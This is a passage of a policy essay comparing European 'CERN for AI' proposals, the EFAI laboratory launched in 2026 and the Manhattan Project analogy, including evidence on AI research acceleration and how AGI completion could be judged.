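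The Mission's most obvious gap is that its job does not include building frontier models. Its platform will train models for particular sciences, while general-purpose models come from companies that decide what to build next. Zhang regards this as a retreat by the American state, which in the 1940s owned the "engine of innovation" and controlled the patents, and now must wait its turn as a customer. The structural point is sound. Amazon alone has pledged up to $50 billion for AI and supercomputing infrastructure for government customers, ten times what the agencies had committed to the Mission by July 2026.

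Zhang overstates the point in one place. He reads the order as telling the energy secretary to "secure access" to proprietary data, as if the government had to ask for it. In the order, "secure" is an adjective. The platform is to offer its users secure access to data, much of which the government already owns and companies would like to have. As a customer with valuable data to trade, the government is in a stronger position than Zhang's comparison with a tenant implies.

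The order does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and it omits both the multiyear contracts with AI companies and the DX rating that the Commission had asked for. It requires a platform "capable of supporting large-scale model training", which a national frontier project could use as a starting point. Such a project would also need chips on the scale that AI companies now buy them, and many of those companies' employees.

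## Proposals for a CERN for AI, and the European laboratory announced in 2026

Most calls for a CERN for AI start from the fact that Europe has few leading AI companies, whereas an American government could build a national project around the ones it already has. Scientists, lobbyists and politicians have made these calls for nearly ten years and have proposed at least four different kinds of laboratory. In December 2026 seven European countries announced a laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which draws on more than one of these designs.

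### A computing centre for academics

Academic researchers have campaigned the longest for a CERN for AI. In 2018 a group founded CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories now called CAIRNE, and proposed a central facility with more computing power than a university could afford. Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of the network's board, wrote in Science Business that thousands of European scientists and technologists had called for a CERN for AI. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, has also argued for shared academic computing on CERN's model.

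This design is the closest to CERN. Physicists from hundreds of universities use accelerators that none of those universities could build, and AI researchers would use a shared computer in much the same way. Governments would pay for it, and the researchers would publish their results. The centre would not need to sell products or get ahead of other developers. A university group that wanted to know how large models learn could train one itself instead of studying whatever a company had chosen to release.

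CAIRNE's leaders now expect much more from it. Hoos and Irgens call Europe a "technological vassal" of a few American companies, and they want a research centre that restores its technological sovereignty, meaning its ability to build and control the technology it depends on. Better computers for academics would help with that only indirectly, since hospitals and ministries could keep buying American models. The World Wide Web, which Hoos and Irgens count among CERN's unexpected successes, is an awkward precedent because a CERN employee invented it but most of the companies that grew rich from it were American.

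### A European builder of competitive models

In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, published in September 2024, Reddel and Pataki of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, complained that earlier proposals had concentrated on science and academia. They wanted Europe to match the leading private companies by 2026, which they thought would probably take about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, on no more than five campuses with fast connections between them. The think tank's *CERN for AI*, the report behind their article, proposes a single site for researchers and one to five separate sites for computing.

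The Centre for Future Generations followed this with a detailed plan in early 2025. *Building CERN for AI* puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. Elsewhere it estimates that €400 million would buy and connect about 5,000 GB200s. At that price, 200,000 would cost €16 billion, about half the total.

The laboratory would study how models work internally and how to make them reliable, scale up the best results into cutting-edge systems, apply those systems to social problems, and develop better hardware. Its founders should design it so that it could eventually surpass the world's most advanced models, though it would not have to match them at the start.

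The proposal takes its name from CERN but most of its organisation from ARPA, the American military research agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. ARPA gives its programme managers wide freedom to pay outside teams for risky work, and employs few researchers itself. The Centre would add in-house teams for sensitive projects. It also wants the laboratory to pursue several ambitious approaches at once and accept that many will fail, which is closer to the Manhattan Project's work at Oak Ridge in 1943 than to CERN.

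Member countries would keep final control through a board, advised by two panels of independent experts, one on the mission and one on scaling and deployment. The first members would be EU and European Economic Area states and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. They would share the cost with the EU and with companies, and the laboratory would earn money by licensing its technology and renting out computing capacity. Reddel and Pataki also suggest a shareholder system that pays dividends from commercial models. CERN, by contrast, has no shareholders, and its convention requires it to publish.

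The Centre recommends a Joint Undertaking as the legal form. Under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU sets up these bodies with partners, often companies, to carry out research programmes. EU ministers can create one on a proposal from the Commission after consulting the European Parliament, and national parliaments do not have to ratify it.

The economic case relies heavily on trust. The Centre says European organisations hold back from AI because they lack systems they can rely on, and it cites a Deloitte finding that organisations which regard AI results as reliable are 24% more likely to adopt it. The causation may partly run the other way, since organisations that already use AI have had more chance to learn to trust it. A reliable American model would also presumably increase adoption just as much, so the argument for building one in Europe has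 to rest on the fear of dependence.

### A safety laboratory and a pooled frontier effort

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) described an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN and on ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that a group of countries including the United States, China and Russia is building in France. The project would have its own computing power and engineers. It would recruit leading researchers to work out how to make advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse, and would study the most capable models under agreements with the companies that develop them. Governments would not have to run it, because much of the expertise is in companies and civil society.

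The case for sharing is stronger for safety than for most AI research. A company that finds a way to make models safer pays for the work while its competitors also benefit, so companies will probably do too little of it. Rival countries can also share safety results without giving up much of a lead, though some safety techniques also make models more useful. Ho and colleagues recognise that the laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models, where their work may matter most, and that those companies might not want to let outsiders into their most valuable systems.

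One of the paper's co-authors, Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI until October 2024, has since proposed a much larger project, in which many countries and companies would pool their resources to develop advanced AI for civilian use, perhaps at several sites. The aim is to make the technology safe, secure and in the global interest. Brundage doubts that "CERN for AI" is the right name. CERN's founders had no profitable laboratories to give up, whereas his project would need the leading AI companies to contribute their most valuable work. A related proposal called MAGIC would also forbid everyone else to build such systems. Some writers prefer Intelsat, the consortium that ran the first global satellite network, as the model.

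| Design | Purpose | Members | Funding | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic computing centre (CAIRNE, Baldi) | Research that universities cannot afford alone | European states and like-minded countries | Public | Open research |
| European builder (Centre for Future Generations) | Trustworthy models that can compete with American ones | EU and EEA states, with partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada | €30–35 billion over three years, public and private | Open where that is responsible, with tiered access to the rest |
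| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Methods for making advanced AI safe | International, with companies and civil society | Not fixed | Shared safety results, restricted access to companies' models |
| Pooled frontier effort (Brundage) | One joint programme in place of a race | Many countries and companies | Pooled by the members | Secure development, with benefits for everyone |

A politician who endorses a CERN for AI could mean any of these proposals, and they conflict with one another. Academics want to publish, but a laboratory with competitive models has to protect the weights. The AI Safety Project would depend on the goodwill of American companies, while the European builder would compete with those companies for customers. Brundage's effort makes little sense unless the leading countries join, but the Centre wants a European laboratory so that Europe does not have to rely on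 those countries.

### How the Commission took up the phrase

European businesses adopted the comparison with CERN before the European Commission did. In 2021 the German AI Association, which represents AI companies, used it in a campaign for large European AI models that its members could not afford to train separately. In July 2024, while seeking a second term as Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN had. The promise was ambiguous, because a research council normally gives grants to scientists working elsewhere, whereas CERN builds and runs machines.

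By September, as Reddel and Pataki noted, von der Leyen had assigned members of her new team to carry out the idea. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had just published a report on Europe's economy and was warning that Europe might come to depend entirely on foreign AI models.

Von der Leyen used the phrase differently at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for training the most complex models. In a statement quoted in PEX Network's *EU launches InvestAI & AI Champions initiatives, scraps AI Liability Directive*, she called this a "unique public-private partnership, akin to a CERN for AI". She said it would let all of Europe's scientists and companies, "not just the biggest",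 develop very large models.

Companies pledged most of the €200 billion. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?* attributes €150 billion to a pledge from the European AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies, and €50 billion to the Commission's InvestAI programme. The €20 billion was for the first four or five gigafactories. Each would house around 100,000 advanced chips, about four times as many as the EU's existing "AI factories", according to European Interest's *EU’ InvestAI initiative will position Europe as a leader in AI*.

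Like CERN, a gigafactory would let scientists share a machine too expensive for them to buy. They could book time on some of its 100,000 chips, much as physicists book time on an accelerator. But a gigafactory would have no research programme of its own. It would sell or allocate computing time to users, many of them businesses, who would bring their own questions.

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) made the gigafactories part of EU AI policy in April 2025, but the call for bids opened only on 30 July 2026, nearly a year and a half after the Paris speech. By then the number of gigafactories had grown to seven (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). Loupia's *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d’euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin* (2026) reported that seven was the upper limit and that 18 member states supported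 the Commission. Brussels was contributing €5 billion, and the aim was to mobilise more than €30 billion. ntv's *EU-Kommission startet Milliardenprojekt für KI-Gigafabriken* (2026) put public funding at just under €10 billion, which presumably includes the member states' share. That would leave companies to provide about two thirds of the total.

The Commission handled the research side of the original promise separately, through RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), a programme that supports the use of AI in the sciences. Hoos and Irgens criticise the Commission's plans for AI in science as largely a bundle of calls for proposals under Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund. The Centre for Future Generations saw RAISE as a possible central hub for talent, but told the Commission that the programme would benefit from institutional independence.

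### The Frontier AI Initiative

In late 2025 France, Germany and the European Commission announced a plan for a laboratory, the European Frontier AI Initiative. They wanted it to be the best-funded non-profit of its kind in the world, to develop models that "push the frontiers of AI", and to start in the first quarter of 2026. Other countries, investors and philanthropists could join. Private investors would take over any line of research once it was ready for the market.

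The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* welcomed the plan and explained how it would fit with other European programmes. Gigafactories would supply the computing, RAISE would support existing research groups, and the new laboratory would do work that is best kept in-house because it is sensitive or has military uses. The Centre also liked the non-profit form because it would protect researchers from pressure to release products quickly. It cited CERN, which has 24 member countries and researchers of more than 100 nationalities, as a precedent for multinational teams.

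The Centre became more anxious about money during 2025. Early that year, it cited DeepSeek as evidence that a newcomer with modest resources could still enter the field and that the best-funded developers would not necessarily win. By the end of the year, it was citing estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold every year and that, from 2027, only organisations with billion-dollar budgets would be able to train one. Both positions can be true if clever methods lower the cost of entry for a while before rising costs raise it again. But the first supports building a small, inventive laboratory, while the second supports building a very large one.

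The planned start date passed without a launch. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, reported on 6 February that the founders had not settled the laboratory's funding, location or leadership. Their research priorities were clearer and included reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for good results), agents that carry out tasks by themselves, AI for robots and other physical systems, and "world models", which learn to predict how a scene will change.

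### What the founders of EFAI agreed

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) on 2 December 2026, at a summit in Paris chaired by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Élysée's communiqué, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), says they acted "with the European Commission" to combine public computing capacity and private investment in a research laboratory. EFAI is presumably the Frontier AI Initiative with five more countries, since it has the same non-profit form, the same original backers and much the same research interests.

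The countries' main contribution is time on their supercomputers. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) puts this at 100 million GPU-hours a year, roughly what 11,000 GPUs running continuously would provide. Software writes and publishes the site's articles without prior human review, so the figure needs confirmation.

Most of the cash comes from private partners, which have pledged €800 million over five years, or about €160 million a year, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the total initial funding at more than €1 billion and says work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. The other €200 million or so may be public money, or the value of some of the computing time. Each state's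 exact commitment has yet to be fixed, according to Paperjam's *IA*.

The laboratory is to do open research on new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world. This suits its budget, because an organisation with a few hundred million euros a year would struggle to build a better version of what the big American companies already sell, but it might find an approach they have neglected. If EFAI found one and published it, companies with far more chips would try it at full scale, and European firms would have to be quick to benefit first. The plans for the Frontier AI Initiative included spin-out companies, which may be the founders' way of addressing this problem.

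EFAI is also far smaller than the laboratory the Centre for Future Generations proposed. The Centre's plan would cost at least €10 billion a year for three years, which is ten times EFAI's entire initial funding. EFAI's aims fall between those of the Centre's design and CAIRNE's. It offers public computing and open research, as the academics wanted, and Telecompaper describes its purpose as work on frontier models that would reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers.

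The founders do not seem to have presented EFAI as a CERN for AI. The headline and opening of their communiqué call it a historic public-private initiative for sovereign European research and do not mention CERN. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* quotes von der Leyen at the same summit on the dangers of dependence, but not on CERN, and describes the seven-country venture in one line as a way to foster start-ups. Von der Leyen is fond of the phrase "CERN for AI", so somebody may well have used it in a speech, but "public-private" describes EFAI more accurately.

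### CERN's six attributes

Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of "playing with words". To show what a real CERN for AI would require, they list six attributes that CAIRNE considers essential to the original's success:

1. An international treaty created CERN and gives it political legitimacy and financial stability.
2. No company, single country or outside body such as the Commission controls it, and all its money is public.
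3. Each member country sends both a scientific and a political delegate to the governing body.
4. The treaty commits members to substantial, steady funding, so projects can run for decades.
5. Talent, money and equipment are concentrated in one place.
6. Scientists from all over Europe come for a time and then go home, taking what they have learned with them.

| Attribute | Gigafactories | EFAI |
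|---|---|---|
| Treaty | No. An EU programme with 18 member states | No. A non-profit with seven founding states |
| Independence and public money | No. Companies bid, and may pay about two thirds | Partly. Non-profit, but most of the cash is private |
| Scientific and political delegates | No. States decide and scientists advise | Depends on its statutes |
| Long-term money | Partly. Large investments, but no lasting budget for research | Partly. Private pledges for five years, state commitments open |
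| One site | No. Up to seven | Partly. Computers in several countries, one laboratory |
| Circulation of scientists | Weak. Users can work remotely | Possible, if it offers visiting posts |

On this test the gigafactories have little in common with CERN beyond shared machines, and Hoos and Irgens are right to object to the comparison. EFAI is somewhat closer to CERN, mainly because it is a laboratory with its own researchers. It is weakest on independence. If private partners supply four fifths of the cash, they will have considerable influence over what the laboratory studies, whatever its statutes say, and they can decline to renew their pledges after five years. CERN's managers also have to satisfy their funders, but these are governments with no products to sell.

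The choice of delegates determines who can question a decision. Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026) argues that the EU now makes its most important choices about AI through funding programmes and public-private partnerships, which are much harder to scrutinise than legislation. A scientist with a vote on the governing body can ask why the laboratory has bought a certain machine or dropped a line of research, whereas the board is free to ignore the same question from an adviser.

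Concentration on one site matters less for AI than it did for physics. The people who build an accelerator's detectors have to be near it, but an AI researcher can use a computer a thousand kilometres away. The main benefit of a single site would be that researchers could talk to each other every day. The Centre for Future Generations recognised this when it proposed one site for people and several for chips, and EFAI could do the same. Its founders would then have to agree on locations, which European governments tend to argue about at length.

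CAIRNE drew its six attributes from CERN alone, so it is hard to tell which of them caused CERN's success. Euratom, the European atomic energy community, is a useful comparison because it also began with a treaty, in 1957, and with public money for joint research centres. But its money came in five-year programmes, and by the late 1960s its members could no longer agree on a new programme. France, Germany and others were backing reactor designs from their own industries and saw little reason to pay for a common design.

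A treaty was therefore not enough. Euratom lacked the steady funding that Hoos and Irgens emphasise, partly because reactors were commercially valuable. Particle physics was easier to share because nobody expected to sell its results. AI is much more like reactors in this respect, and a French government with a national champion such as Mistral, the country's leading AI developer, would have the same reasons to hesitate over a shared European rival.

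### Would a treaty take too long?

An obvious objection to Hoos and Irgens is that AI advances too quickly for a treaty to keep up. CERN's founders needed almost five years to get from the first proposal to a convention in force. If the cost of a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year, as the Centre for Future Generations believes, it would rise nearly 400-fold over the same period, and a budget negotiated at the start would be far too small by the end. The Centre also wants European ventures to move away from governing by consensus, which it blames for earlier failures.

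Germany has acted with similar urgency. SPRIND, its federal agency for breakthrough innovation, is running a €125 million contest for teams that want to start frontier AI laboratories. Over two years, ten teams can each get up to €3 million, six of them can then get up to €8 million, and three go on to the final stage. Jano Costard, who leads these contests, told Euronews that global competition was moving too fast to wait for others to enter the market, as TechCentral.ie reported. The sums are tiny compared with what American companies spend, but the agency can drop a failing team after a few months, which a treaty organisation could not easily do to a member.

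The alternatives have also been slow, which weakens the argument from speed. The Commission took 17 months to go from announcing the gigafactories to inviting bids for them. If EFAI starts on time, it will do so about a year and a half after France and Germany announced its predecessor. At the Centre's rate, costs grow more than sixfold in that time. Much of the delay in such projects comes from deciding who pays, who leads and where the building goes, and governments have to settle those questions under any legal form.

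CERN's founders began work before their treaty took effect. They set up a provisional council in February 1952, a little over two years after the first proposal, chose Geneva as the site that October, and broke ground in May 1954 while some parliaments were still considering the treaty. CERN's Council formally decides by vote and does not require consensus, so no single member can veto the budget.

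EFAI's founders could follow the same order, starting with a non-profit and negotiating a treaty while it operates. They would then learn which countries were willing to pay before asking any parliament to ratify a decades-long commitment. But private partners who had paid for the first five years might expect to keep their influence, and governments that had got a laboratory cheaply might see no reason to spend more.

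## Whether AI has a goal that a project can finish

The Manhattan Project and CERN were founded for very different purposes. The Manhattan Project had to deliver a working bomb. Physicists could find out whether they had succeeded by detonating one, and theory had told them beforehand that they probably would. They trusted the theory so much that nobody tested the uranium design before it was used on Hiroshima. CERN has no final deliverable. Its members fund research into open questions in physics, and each answer usually raises more questions.

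CERN also knew from theory where to look. Before the Large Hadron Collider existed, physicists had worked out that without a Higgs boson or something else in its place, their equations would give probabilities above 100% at energies the collider could reach. So they were almost certain to find something with it. AI developers have no such assurance. They can predict fairly well how much a larger training run will improve a model's guesses about the next word, but not which new abilities will come with it.

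### Martin and Halina's five differences

In 2019 the historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher of science Marta Halina argued in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that a crash programme for AI would lack most of what made the original succeed. Some of their objections now look weak, but the one about the goal still holds.

They argue first that the bomb's engineers could draw on half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, whereas nobody understood the principles of intelligence, which made AI a much riskier investment. The physics was less settled than this suggests. Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first chain reaction only in December 1942, and measurements in 1944 forced Los Alamos to abandon its first plutonium design for a harder one. A better reply is that AI developers have made enormous progress without an agreed theory of intelligence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating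 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied research at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. Without a theory, however, developers can't calculate how far they still have to go.

Martin and Halina also argue that the bomb was a complicated problem but a clear one: get enough of the right atoms into a small enough space. AGI has no comparable description, and researchers disagree about how they would recognise it. Groves's task was less certain at the time than it seems in hindsight. He recalled that the Chicago physicists told him in 1942 that their estimate of the material needed for a bomb might be wrong by a factor of ten, and he compared himself to a caterer told to expect between ten and a thousand guests. Still, he knew that he had to produce enough material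 for a bomb. People who want a more precise goal for AI now usually propose a system that can do AI research by itself.

Talent was also unusually concentrated in the 1940s. Refugees from central Europe had joined a rising generation of American physicists, and the war let the government put most of the relevant experts to work on one goal. Today's AI researchers work for competing companies, but models now do part of the research, and whoever has the chips can run many copies of them.

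The objection about money no longer holds. Martin and Halina put the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $30 billion in 2019 dollars and doubted that any single AI project would come near it. Amazon alone has since planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026).

Martin and Halina also thought that nothing in AI matched the fear of a Nazi bomb, and that a goal as vague as AI's could hardly inspire such fear. Some forecasters are now very frightened, but not of failing to finish, as the scientists at Los Alamos were. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to overtake human researchers soon, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls for an industry-wide pause for that reason. This kind of fear could stop a project as easily as speed it up.

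Martin and Halina accept only one likeness between the Manhattan Project and AI development, that building the technology is just part of success. Nuclear scientists foresaw the arms race, and a group in Chicago argued in the Franck Report against using the bomb militarily, but officials used it anyway. Martin and Halina expect AI experts to have as little say. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws the opposite lesson, that scientists have considerable influence and so a heavy responsibility. This is more convincing for 1942, when the Army could not have built a bomb without them, than for the summer of 1945, when it nearly had one. The desert test showed that the bomb worked, but no equivalent test could show that anyone had succeeded in managing it, and governments are still trying to do so.

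Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid, which grew piecemeal, began in private hands and had pervasive but diffuse effects. Nobody ever finished the grid, but governments did finish projects within it. About one American farm in ten had electricity in the mid-1930s, and about nine in ten by the early 1950s, after a federal programme of loans for rural power lines. The Genesis Mission, with its list of scientific challenges, is closer to that kind of programme than to the race for a bomb.

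### When money would be enough

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) agreed that AI was probably not ready for a Manhattan Project but argued that it might become ready, perhaps suddenly. They asked how anyone could tell when AGI was close enough for money and organisation to deliver it within a few years. They called a period when this is possible a *runway* and an attempt to use it a *sprint*.

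Whether a sprint works depends on the problem's *surface area*, or how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. Even if the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 the work consisted of separate problems, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, so extra money brought the bomb closer.

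In 2020, Levin and Maas described a possible "runway" for AI, a period when the path to AGI is clear enough that a Manhattan Project-style effort could greatly shorten the time needed to reach it. They thought this period most likely still lay ahead, partly because no AI company had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding. They also considered that it might already have begun without most people noticing, or might never come because a single cheap discovery would suddenly turn existing systems into AGI. They warned that governments could misjudge when this period had begun, and regarded the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s as a crash program that began without a runway.

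They proposed six signs to look for:

1. Researchers have a list of well-defined sub-problems whose solutions would add up to AGI.
2. They know how results depend on inputs such as data, computing and time.
3. Progress depends more on capital than on rare insights.
4. There are several possible ways round each obstacle.
5. Tests give quick feedback.
6. Companies and governments behave as though AGI were within reach.

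### The signs in late 2026

Companies are now spending as though AGI were close. The American government sometimes talks as though it were, but its main AI programme does not aim at AGI.

The best evidence on how results depend on inputs is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

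The trend is more robust than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

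None of this gives a project manager a point at which to stop. The AI Futures Project has tried to work out what horizon would mean that AI had automated coding, in the sense that a leading AI company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI for the work. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, cut his estimate of that horizon from three years to one, at 80% reliability, because a new model had impressed him. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, tripling the target adds less than six months, so a disagreement about a finite target matters less than one might expect. But if no finite horizon is enough, a project can't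 use the trend to tell when it has finished.

In 2020, Levin and Maas doubted that doubling the number of researchers would double the number of discoveries. Capital matters more now because it also buys AI research labour. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training models. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. METR estimated that Anthropic as a whole was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

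Feedback is quick when a computer can check the answer and much slower when people have to judge it. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Company data are consistent with these results. At 80% reliability, extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's (Naam, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 2026). Some products also need trials in the outside world, where people may not want to be test subjects, which Cotra and Narayanan discuss as a limit on the pace of development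 in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*

Money can pay for several approaches at once, as it did at Oak Ridge, but AI researchers tend to work on the same popular ideas. *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 AI Snake Oil essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, named this herding as a possible bottleneck. It also listed learning on the job, without a separate update to the model's training, as an open research problem. Nobody has a complete list of such problems, so the sign that Levin and Maas put first is still missing. The evidence fits a runway towards automating the parts of AI research whose results can be checked, but it is much less certain whether that runway continues to AGI.

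Lifland and colleagues think AI probably does have a goal that a project can finish, because automated researchers would solve the remaining problems. In November 2026 they all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They use the term for the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main new evidence was METR's study of Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, an acceleration that large had a probability below 4% under even their most aggressive model.

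Such forecasts leave a new government project little time. Groves needed almost three years from taking command to the first test. On that schedule, a project founded now would finish in late 2029, well after the forecasters expect the companies to succeed. If the forecasters are wrong, one likely reason is that AI research runs into an obstacle that money cannot remove, which a crash programme would also face. A government could save time by taking over work already under way, as Aschenbrenner imagined, rather than starting a new project.

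### Collider results and commercial products

CERN has never had an end point, so a CERN for AI would not need one, but it would need questions that a shared machine can settle. CERN's Council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, the first collisions came in 2009, and the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 settled whether the particle exists.

A frontier model goes out of date in months. Fable 5 replaced Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's flagship in June 2026, according to Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*. By 9 November Anthropic had also released Fable 5.1 and 5.2. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 but with fewer safeguards, substantially better than Fable 5.1 at checkable tasks. These are products with paying customers. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, already had annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion in the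 spring.

An academic computing centre or a safety laboratory could work on lasting questions, such as how large models learn. Their findings might still hold for later models, although researchers would have to check. But a European builder of competitive models would have to replace each model within months for as long as it wanted customers, so CERN's long planning cycles are a poor guide for it.

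The historian Adam Tooze argues that this commercial setting separates AI from the Manhattan Project. His article appeared in the Financial Times in October 2026, and Al Bayan published it in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"). In his account, the bomb project was a model of state-run industrial policy, while AI came from the private sector, out of the technical and commercial logic behind search engines and advertising. Technology companies first paid for it from their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as the race for AGI grew more expensive. The people in charge are therefore businessmen with huge conflicts of interest, and when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation, listeners suspect them of protecting their market position.

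In the companion post *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) repeats a colleague's remark that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Investors in AI, by contrast, need the work to continue. Tooze also thinks historical analogies console people because they come with an ending, often a fairly happy one.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the United States kept making bombs after the Manhattan Project finished its work. Tooze himself cites a Brookings estimate that the country spent $5.5 trillion on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996, and notes that contractors worked hard to keep the money coming.

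A vague goal can even help to raise money. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that the promise of AGI keeps attracting investment because nobody can check it now, whereas a narrowly defined technology such as insulin recovers less easily from failure. This explains some of the enthusiasm for AGI, but investors in 2026 can also point to products that work.

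### What "done" would mean

Suppose a government founded all three projects today and hired an auditor to certify when each was complete.

| | Bomb | Collider | AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done when | A device explodes with the force of thousands of tons of TNT | Beams reach the planned energy and detectors record the collisions | A system meets the founders' definition of AGI |
| Evidence | The explosion | Beam measurements; for a discovery, a signal that chance alone would produce about once in 3.5 million tries | Test scores, trials on real work, the pace of further research |
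| Who judges | Anyone watching | Engineers for the machine; for a discovery, two teams with separate detectors, then other physicists | The developer, or outsiders to whom it gives access |

Deciding whether the Large Hadron Collider is finished takes some judgement. Engineers designed it for collisions at 14 trillion electronvolts, and it reached 13.6 trillion in 2022. People generally consider it finished anyway, because its purpose was to produce discoveries.

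The auditor of the AGI project would have a much harder job. Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI by whether they refer to a system's effects on the world, its inner workings or its performance in tests. Effects such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work appear only after businesses widely adopt the system, which may take decades. Inner workings are hard to observe. Test scores are easy to check, but developers can train a system to pass the tests without making it useful. The US-China Commission's definition might require the auditor to both pass and fail the same system.

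Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gave it exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI arrived. Under terms from late 2025, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, OpenAI would declare that it had built AGI and an independent panel of experts would verify the claim. The companies dropped this condition in April 2026. Directions on Microsoft reports that OpenAI's payments now run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". With billions of dollars at stake, the companies chose a fixed date over a panel's decision about whether AGI had been built, though they may have had reasons other than the difficulty of that decision.

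Anthropic's safety policy uses a numerical milestone short of AGI. The milestone is met if capabilities are advancing twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In November 2026 the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Readers cannot settle the matter because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

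A state project could give its judges full access, but they would still need a definition of success. Officials who had promised Congress a victory would be tempted to choose a definition the project was about to meet, while managers who wanted to keep their budget might prefer one that stayed just out of reach. The government would know when the work was finished if it ordered something narrower, such as a system that finds and repairs the flaws in a specified set of military software. But few people would expect that system alone to decide a contest with China, and winning that contest is the main reason for wanting a Manhattan Project.

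## Secrecy and openness

A state that built advanced AI to beat a rival would have to stop the rival from copying it. The Manhattan Project seems to be only a partial model for this. Germany and Japan never learned its details, but the Soviet Union did, and the secrecy slowed the work. CERN has to publish its results, but it has never had much that others would want to steal.

### How wartime secrecy worked

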